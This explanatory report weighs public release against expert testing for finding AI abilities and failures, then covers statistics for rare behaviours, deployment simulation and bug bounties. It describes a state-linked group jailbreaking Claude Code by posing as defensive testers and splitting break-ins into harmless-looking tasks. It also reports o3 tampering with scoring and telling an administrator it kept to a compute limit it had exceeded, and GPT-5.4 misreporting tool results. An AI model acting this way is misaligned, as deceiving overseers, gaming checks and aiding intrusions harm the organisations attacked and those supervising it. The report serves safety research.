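OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, online by March 2025, explains the reasoning. The company once expected a sudden jump from AI systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. That expectation called for more caution with existing systems than their abilities seemed to warrant, so in 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 language model. It now expects a long series of systems, each more useful than the last. If that is right, experience with the current system is the best guide to the next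 one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI also argues that gradual release gives society time to adjust, and had earlier said that real-world use made its rules on risky behaviour more nuanced. The important claim for discovery, though, is that users bring purposes and circumstances that no test plan contains.

The argument works only if the mistakes are small enough to recover from and the developer hears about them. If progress comes in jumps, years of experience with mild systems could be a poor guide to a dangerous one. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objects instead to the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks OpenAI's post biases the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would be a bad rule, since a company that waits for proof of danger will treat every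 gap in its testing as a reason to go ahead.

OpenAI has since restated the principle more cautiously in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had given a limited number of its staff access to a model that can work alone for long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is a good argument for watching a model do real work before trusting it. But this was internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model for its own work, and the example supports that practice at least as well as it supports public release.

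OpenAI's latest launch also combines expert testing with public use. In September 2026 the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow within days, but it reserved the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI evidently doesn't rely on the public to explore the abilities that worry it most.

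### Sums, a kernel flaw and some old mathematics problems

Kojima and colleagues measured step-by-step prompting in 2022, but users had found a version of it nearly two years earlier. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, its 2020 language model, had shown that the model did badly at simple arithmetic such as multiplication. In July 2020, about a month after OpenAI began letting outsiders use GPT-3, some of them found that it could solve arithmetic problems it otherwise got wrong if they wrote a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. A number of these users were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model. The essayist Gwern, who recorded many early experiments with GPT-3, writes that enthusiasts discussed the trick widely and that several academic groups later rediscovered it.

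The game probably helped because players were already writing dialogue and had no reason to stop at one line, whereas a tester measuring arithmetic naturally writes a question and marks the answer. Gwern also describes users who had GPT-3 write web-page code from a plain description of some buttons, or match emoji with plausible colour codes.

This is the clearest case of users finding an ability that testing had missed, because the published tests had suggested the ability was absent. But the users had only striking examples, and establishing how well the trick worked required controlled comparisons like Kojima and colleagues'. These users were not quite the general public, because OpenAI chose who could use its programming interface in 2020. AI Dungeon, though, brought in people whom no one would have recruited as testers.

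The discovery of a flaw in Linux with OpenAI's o3 at first looks like another embarrassment for testers. OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 16 April 2025. In its system card, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 59% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles when given 12 attempts at each. It could not complete either of two simulated network attacks without being given part of the solution. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, also tested o3, which solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular concluded that the model did not pose a significant risk as a tool for attackers.

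Five weeks after o3's release, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* how the model had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on many of the world's servers. He had been checking ksmbd, a part of the kernel that shares files over a network, as a break from his usual work on AI tools. When o3 came out, he tried it on a flaw he had already found by hand.

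That flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it. An attacker may be able to put something else there in the meantime. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, a short explanation of the software and an instruction to look for this type of flaw. He sent the same request 100 times through OpenAI's ordinary paid interface, without any other tools. o3 found the known flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and produced 28 false alarms (the counts add up to 102, so some runs may have included more than one report). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs out of 100 and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. o3's lead over Sonnet 3.7 could easily be luck, but its lead over Sonnet 3.5 probably isn't.

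Heelan then gave o3 a larger piece of the software, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once. But another report described a flaw he hadn't known of. Two connections can share a login session, and if one logs off, the kernel discards the user's record while the other connection may still be using it. Heelan also realised from the report that his proposed repair for the earlier flaw was inadequate. He put the ratio of useful results to noise at about 1 to 50. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the new flaw with links to the code changes that fix it.

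The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Irregular was assessing how much o3 would help an attacker, and thought it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled one. Heelan is an expert who chose promising code, named the type of flaw to look for and was willing to read a lot of useless output. A commenter on his post pointed out that the new flaw closely resembled the one he was already using as a test, so he had steered the search more than the headline suggests. OpenAI had also warned that its results were probably lower bounds, and had not claimed that o3 couldn't find flaws. The model had succeeded in 29% of Irregular's attempts in the category that included finding them.

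Heelan could have run the same 200 requests without a public release if OpenAI had given him the model a month earlier. But someone at OpenAI would have had to think of inviting him, and his half-finished audit of an obscure file-sharing program was unlikely to be on anyone's list of tests. Public release got the model to him without that foresight, and I suspect most of its value for finding useful abilities comes from reaching people the developer would not have thought to invite.

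Findings in mathematics are easier to check. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of the hundreds of open problems that Paul Erdős left, and people have been working through it with AI models. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about, which is useful but different from solving the problems. In January 2026, about a month after GPT-5.2 was released, users produced a proof of problem 728 with it. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously and that no one had found an earlier solution.

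A bigger result came in about May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. No member of the public had used that model, so the result counts as the developer's discovery, though people may remember it alongside the users' proofs.

### Behaviour that testers half saw

Public use has also exposed unwanted behaviour. In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Within about ten days, several of them had published long conversations in which it became hostile. In another, it declared its love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited them to five exchanges. It also admitted that it hadn't fully foreseen people talking to the search chatbot for entertainment, so the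 episode fits the argument for iterative deployment well.

The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

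OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. It didn't mention that anyone had noticed a problem before the launch. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, disclosed much more.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring those with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

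The result then generally did well in the company's automated tests, but none of those used to decide on launches measured flattery. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with other users'. Those given the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' data over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

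The experts had the better evidence before launch, although it was vague, so users did not simply find what experts had missed. Users' ratings had probably contributed to the fault in training, since a thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer, and people can like flattery. The first users to try the model then helped to get it released. Users gave a useful warning a few days later, when there were far more of them and they could describe in their own words what was bothering them.

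OpenAI says it learned from the release how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Its testers could hardly have told it this, because it was a fact about users rather than the model, and it made the model's flattery matter more. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B test results look good.

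### An ability shown by an attack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much more harmful case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it labels GTG-1002, using its programming tool Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a few successful break-ins.

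The attackers chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs, most of which looked legitimate in isolation. They also told Claude that it was helping a real security firm with defensive testing. This jailbreak worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent between one and four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. Anthropic also estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools and put their own effort into connecting them to Claude.

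Claude also made things up. It said it had obtained working passwords when it hadn't, and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's own tests had already shown hacking ability doubling in six months, and the company had predicted that the trend would continue, though it says it was struck by how quickly the abilities had developed at scale. The campaign also provided evidence that tests on AISI's undefended practice networks can't, because its targets were real organisations, some of them large and presumably well protected, and a few of the attacks succeeded. But Anthropic doesn't give an exact number of successes or describe the victims' defences, so the campaign can't be used to measure how well Claude performs against a defended system.

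The account comes only from Anthropic, which could see only what passed through its own service. It names no victims and publishes no technical traces that outsiders could check. It also had to correct its summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The general picture may well be right, but the 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate.

Learning this way harmed the organisations that the group broke into, and they had not agreed to take part in a test. Anthropic closed the accounts it identified over about ten days, notified those affected and improved its detection. It argues that releasing such models is justified because defenders need the same abilities, and says that its investigators used Claude heavily to analyse the attack. That may justify release overall, but it doesn't show that release is a good way to learn about danger.

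### The cases compared

| Finding | Who found it, and how soon | What the developer or testers knew | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 can do sums in steps (2020) | hobbyists and game players, about a month after access opened | tests had shown poor arithmetic | almost nobody |
| o3 can find a new kernel flaw (2025) | one expert, five weeks after release | tests had shown some skill, and OpenAI called them lower bounds | the expert, in time spent on false alarms |
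| GPT-5.2 can prove an open Erdős problem (2026) | users, about a month after release | internal work on mathematics was already under way | mathematicians who checked the claims |
| Bing's chatbot turns hostile in long chats (2023) | users and journalists, within about ten days | Microsoft had not fully foreseen such use | users |
| GPT-4o flatters people (2025) | users and OpenAI staff, about two days after release | some testers felt that something was off | users |
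| Claude can do most of the work in real break-ins (2025) | attackers, then Anthropic's investigators, about four months after Claude Code's general release | tests had shown rapidly rising ability | the organisations attacked |

The GPT-3 case is the only clear example of users finding an ability that published tests had suggested was absent. In most of the other cases, the ability was already known or suspected, and public use showed that it mattered more than the developer had realised or that it appeared in circumstances nobody had tested.

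### Why famous discoveries are a poor sample

These cases are well known because they were surprising and somebody published them. Millions of people use a new model, find nothing unusual and never write about it. We therefore can't infer from these cases how often public use reveals something important, or whether an hour of it is more useful than an hour of testing by a specialist.

Successful expert testing is also easy to overlook, because users never encounter the faults that a developer fixes before launch. Suppose a model has 20 serious faults. Testers find 15, which the developer fixes, and users later find 4 of the remaining 5. News reports would then describe 4 faults that testers missed, even though testers had found nearly four times as many.

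Such a list leaves out what expert testers found before release, some of which is described in the o3 system card. METR tested early versions of o3 and its smaller sibling, o4-mini, for 15 days. In one task, which was to make a piece of software run faster, METR found that o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. Apollo Research found that o3 sometimes misled people about what it had done. In one simulation, the model raised its own computing allowance from 100 credits to 500, against instructions, and then told an administrator that it had kept to the original limit. These findings should count in favour of expert testing if Heelan's discovery counts in favour of public use.

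A fair comparison would take one model and record every important ability or fault people found, who found it first, and how much effort testers and users had each put in. Even that record would omit whatever nobody had found. Users also far outnumber testers and have much more time, which gives rare behaviour many more chances to appear, so finding more wouldn't by itself show that users search better.

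Some discoveries made after release might have been possible without it. OpenAI might have caught GPT-4o's flattery by giving its testers' doubts more weight, and a test for flattery would have been a small burden compared with exposing hundreds of millions of people to it. The GPT-3 discovery would have been harder to make before release, because the company would have had to guess that the right testers were people playing a fantasy game.

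Public reports can also understate what AI systems can do, which matters most for dangerous abilities. Heelan and GPT-3's early users wanted others to know what they had found, but a criminal who finds that a model can break into company networks has good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because the group's activity was so intense, and a slower or more careful group might have escaped notice. Developers automatically analyze usage to look for such people, but each company sees only its own service.

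Counts of known misuse are hard to interpret. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and reports about it, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 labels like Anthropic's "GTG-1002". A longer list could mean that more people were misusing Claude, that Anthropic was looking harder, or both. It can't include anyone Anthropic failed to detect.

This makes public use much better at revealing some things than others. People who discover a useful ability usually share it, and people annoyed by a chatbot usually complain. But an attacker may be the first to discover a dangerous ability, and the developer may hear about it only after someone has been harmed.

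## How many trials does it take to find a rare ability or failure?

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the public's advantage in numbers is worth, and when a few well-aimed tests are worth more.

### The chance of seeing something at least once

Suppose a behaviour appears in a share p of trials, where a trial might be a conversation, a single request or one attempt at a task. The chance that one trial doesn't show it is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds in another, the chance that n trials all fail to show it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

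1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a tester has a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 conversations, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. For rare failures, this chance depends almost entirely on the expected number of occurrences, which is the failure rate multiplied by the number of conversations. Even when that number is one, the tester has a 37% chance of never seeing the failure.

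Testers often run n trials, see nothing, and want to know how common the behaviour could still be. They usually find the rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of showing nothing. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n trials without the behaviour, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n.

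A million trials with no occurrence therefore allow a rate of up to three in a million, or about 3,000 occurrences in a billion uses. The true number may be zero, since 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate.

Expensive tests leave much more room for doubt. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten runs at its simulated company network. A model that failed all ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. (The shortcut would give 30%, because it is only accurate above about 30 trials.)

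Drug researchers have the same problem with side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators recommend the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in any trial but were later reported by patients, and advise against calculating frequencies from voluntary reports.

The value of a clean result also depends on the testers' ability to notice the problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no harm. If testers notice only a share d of occurrences, the upper limit rises to 3/(n × d). In the automated tests behind GPT-4o's launch, d was zero for flattery, so no number of clean results would have put an upper limit on how often it occurred.

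### Why numbers alone don't decide it

In an invented example, experts hold 500 sessions with a new model and the public holds 10 million. Bringing out ability A takes specialist knowledge, while ability B appears in unusual everyday use.

| | 500 expert sessions | 10 million public sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Ability A | p = 0.01 per session, so 99% likely to find it | p = 10⁻⁸ per session, so 10% likely |
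| Ability B | p = 10⁻⁵ per session, so 0.5% likely | p = 10⁻⁶ per session, so almost certain |

The public has 20,000 times as many sessions, so the experts are more likely to find an ability only if each of their sessions is more than 20,000 times as likely to reveal it as a public session. An expert session is a million times as likely to reveal ability A, but only ten times as likely to reveal ability B.

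Different numbers would give different winners. With a billion public sessions, the public would almost certainly find ability A too.

The tiny public rate for ability A may also be an average over a few experts and many users with almost no chance of finding it. Perhaps one public session in a million belongs to somebody with the right knowledge, who has the same 1% chance as an invited expert. Ten million public sessions would then include about ten expert ones, which again gives a 10% chance of discovery. Heelan's discovery of the Linux flaw fits this description, since he was a specialist who happened to be a paying user of o3. A developer that wants to find such an ability before release should recruit more specialists instead of admitting another million ordinary users.

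### When testers think alike

The 99% figure depends on the 500 expert sessions being independent, which is unlikely if a few people run all of them. Suppose ten experts run 50 sessions each, and ability A appears only if the tester has a particular idea. One expert in a hundred has the idea and would bring out the ability in every session, while the rest never would. The average rate is still 1% per session, but the team has only ten independent chances, so the probability of discovery falls from 99% to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Real testers vary their approach more than this, so a real team's probability would lie between 10% and 99%.

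Teams can also share a blind spot. If there is a chance b that nobody looks in the right area, perhaps because the instructions left it out, the chance of discovery becomes

(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

More sessions cannot raise the chance of finding the ability above 1 − b. If b is 30%, a team with unlimited time would still have a 30% chance of missing it. The wording of red-teaming instructions therefore matters even for a large team.

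Public use is also less varied than the number of users suggests. Millions of people ask for help with the same homework, and once somebody posts a jailbreak online, thousands of others copy it. Organisers of expert tests can assign testers to different areas, so that they overlap less and try a wider range of things than if they chose for themselves.

### From a small test to a large deployment

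So far p has been the same for every trial of a given kind, but some requests are far more likely than others to get a harmful answer. If request i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few requests with the largest pᵢ, which a small test will probably miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast those probabilities.

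Jones and colleagues start with a set of perhaps 1,000 requests, none of which has produced the harmful answer. Each request is still informative, because the model gave the harmful answer some probability. They measure this probability either by reading the model's own probabilities for a particular answer or by sending the same request many times and counting how often the answer appears.

Jones and colleagues next convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the riskiest requests, the score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They therefore fit a line through the ten highest scores and extend it to the size of the planned deployment.

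As an invented example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. On the straight line, −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in requests, so p becomes its square root. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have a probability of 1%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10%. A developer who ran only the first 1,000 requests, once each, would almost certainly have seen no failures.

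The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests about each one, and Jones and colleagues' method used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest risk among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. On average they were off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while the simpler method did so 72% of the time.

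The average error is too large to treat the forecast as a precise rate. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and developers can still use the method as a warning that a risk will grow. In a smaller and more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, its predictions of when the riskiest request would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on a choice similar to the one between experts and the public. With a fixed budget, a tester could use a better model to write a few attacks or a cheaper model to write many more. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Where the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

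The forecasts only hold if the test requests come from the same mix as the real ones and the people sending them don't change tactics in response to the model, as a determined attacker does. Someone also has to specify the harmful behaviour in advance. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but they say deployed models handle billions of requests a day. They think forecasting for billions would need only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 requests to a billion means extending the line twice as far as they checked it.

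Other researchers make the rare event more common and then correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each of the altered model's answers by how likely the original model was to give it. They can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answer 95% of the time. But this measures the risk for one given request, so testers still need to know which requests to try.

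In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a small probability into larger ones. If one request in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those a very long answer, and one in ten of those an extreme one, the chance of an extreme answer is one in 1,000. Their procedure needs as few as 200 trials because it concentrates on requests that have already passed the earlier stages. However, they generate the requests artificially and warn that the results do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

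### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

These methods all start with a behaviour that someone has named. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance of seeing something entirely new while he was breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose testers sort the failures they see into kinds. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial shows a new kind is

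number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of trials

To see why, suppose a randomly chosen past trial had come last. It would have shown something new only if its kind of failure appeared in no other trial. If the next trial is like the past ones, it has about the same chance of showing something new.

In another invented example, 10,000 test conversations produce 40 kinds of failure, 12 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation will contain a new kind of failure is 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12%. At that rate, a million conversations after release would include about 1,200 with a kind of failure that never appeared in testing. The estimate doesn't show whether these would be hundreds of different failures or one repeated many times, or how serious they would be, because it counts all failures equally.

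*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to software testing by treating undiscovered program behaviours like undiscovered species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the estimate is useful even if testers find no errors. Testers can sort the program's ordinary behaviour into kinds, and since an error would be a new kind, the chance of seeing an error can't be higher than the chance of seeing any new kind.

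The estimate is less useful for very rare failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the true chance lies within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N) of the estimate after N trials. At 95% confidence, that margin is about 5 percentage points for 10,000 trials and 0.5 points for a million. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the real error is usually much smaller, but a margin of one in 200 is too wide to rule out a catastrophe that happens once in a million uses.

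Developers can also end up with too low an estimate if they check it repeatedly and stop when it looks low enough, because each check is another chance for it to be low by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper limit on the rate of new kinds of failure that stays valid however often the developer checks. They imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that this rate is at least u. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, so large winnings are evidence that the rate is below u. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than Good–Turing limits, both with and without an adjustment for repeated checks. The method still requires test tasks that resemble future use, or that differ from it in a way the developer can correct for.

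Comparing the findings of two teams is another way to estimate the total number of faults. If two independent teams each find 20 faults and only 5 are the same, the second team found a quarter of the first team's faults. It probably found about a quarter of all the faults, which suggests a total of around 80. If the teams think alike, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

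### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The most direct way to get realistic test requests is to take them from real users. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for this called Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how it works.

OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. OpenAI uses an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and graders built on GPT-5 to count known kinds. If a behaviour appears in 20 of 100,000 replies, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. It later runs the same graders on real conversations with the released model to check the forecast.

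The ChatGPT study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded corporate accounts, OpenAI's programming interface, its coding tool and conversations with attached files.

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or extremism, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model hadn't. They registered their forecasts and statistical tests so they couldn't quietly change them after seeing the results.

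OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, simply calls these predictions pre-registered. According to the full paper, Williams and colleagues filed the first forecasts on 6 March, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April, after it, because they had made the simulation more realistic. They report that nobody on the team had looked at the real results by then. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the figures they compared the forecasts with.

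Across three launches, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied a lot.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
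| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as forecast, the largest forecast error for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

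In 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of harmful content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the 13.

But in the main registered test, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation's forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was also closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but that comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always off by at least that factor for those behaviours. Developers also can't tell before release which behaviours will change that much.

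The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later simulation of that launch by Williams and colleagues showed that the audit would have caught it. They know of no other significant new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations from these launches, and they accept that catching one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

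### Can the model tell, and can outsiders do it?

The conversations are real, so they contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real use, in simulated use and in several traditional tests.

| Sign that GPT-5.2 recognises a test | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the conversation a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
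| Mentions in its reasoning that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests |
| Reasons about how people are overseeing it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

This is strong evidence that replayed conversations look natural to the model. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations with users. A new model would be continuing an older model's conversations and might notice the unfamiliar style. *EvalDetectBench* found that such judgements depend partly on who wrote the transcript.

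Replay is harder when a model uses tools, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair mistook the simulated one for it only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator was given the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

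Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. These came from people who used ChatGPT for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their chats. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions were also right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

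For dishonesty and similar behaviours, the graders normally read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Without it, the average error on WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An evaluator with early access to a model could get a rough forecast without seeing anyone's private chats. So far this has only worked on OpenAI's models, and WildChat's users were also using OpenAI's models, so it may work less well for other developers.

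### What replay cannot catch

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations.

New kinds of misbehaviour have to be even more common to be detected. In the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. They assumed that the audit would reliably detect a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The rule of three, which assumes that a single sighting is enough, would give about 1 in 230,000.

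The biggest gap is in new uses of new abilities. People mostly ask a model for things they think it can do, so old conversations contain few requests for what only the new model can do. Conversations with a model that was bad at finding software flaws would include few like Heelan's. The ChatGPT study also left out the programming interface he used. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that correcting for rare events wouldn't help if the old conversations don't bring out a new ability. Using the latest conversations helps with gradual changes in what people ask, but it misses requests that people will make only after they learn about a new ability.

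The method also tests only one new reply per conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several replies, but those experiments measured ordinary misbehaviour. Attackers reword requests that are refused, and the rewording in a replayed attack was written in response to the old model's refusals. Replaying the GTG-1002 hackers' small requests one at a time would show how Claude responded to each, but not that together they amounted to a break-in.

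## What do bug bounties and public red-teaming contests add?

Developers can pay outsiders to find new attacks on the current model. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report flaws of a stated kind, and software companies have long used bounties to find security flaws in their code. A contest is similar but has a closing date, and usually gives prizes to whoever succeeds first or most often. A public event brings in a crowd, many of them beginners, for a few hours or days, and its organisers often care as much about who takes part as about the flaws they find.

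These exercises can reach more people than an expert team includes, and unlike most ordinary users, those people are trying to break something.

### What an organiser has to decide

The terms of a bounty largely determine what people can find through it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which is mostly about biological threats, shows the main choices. People apply through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other companies. Accepted applicants get a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the current filters. The best argument for restricting entry is that Anthropic could hardly give such questions to everyone who asked, but somebody with a good idea and no track record may not get in.

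Anthropic pays only for universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that get harmful answers to a wide range of requests. A narrow jailbreak, which works on one question, is less useful to somebody planning an attack, who would need answers to many. A bounty on narrow jailbreaks would also attract many small variations on the same trick.

The reward is up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. In a biology bounty for GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) instead offered $25,000 to the first entrant to get all ten questions answered with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. Paying only the first winner limits the cost but gives everyone else a reason to stop once someone has won, so the company may learn about only one or two weaknesses.

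An organiser also has to choose between released and unreleased systems. Anthropic ran one of its early bounties, with rewards of up to $15,000, on a safety system it hadn't yet deployed. In Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, participants attacked an updated set of filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for rewards of up to $25,000. Testing before release lets the developer repair a system before anyone can misuse it. The standing programme tests the live product, which shows whether the safeguards still work after months of changes to the model and the filters.

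Organisers must also decide what participants may publish. Most of the AI bounties that test for dangerous knowledge let participants publish almost nothing, which makes the results hard to judge.

### A hacker conference, 2023

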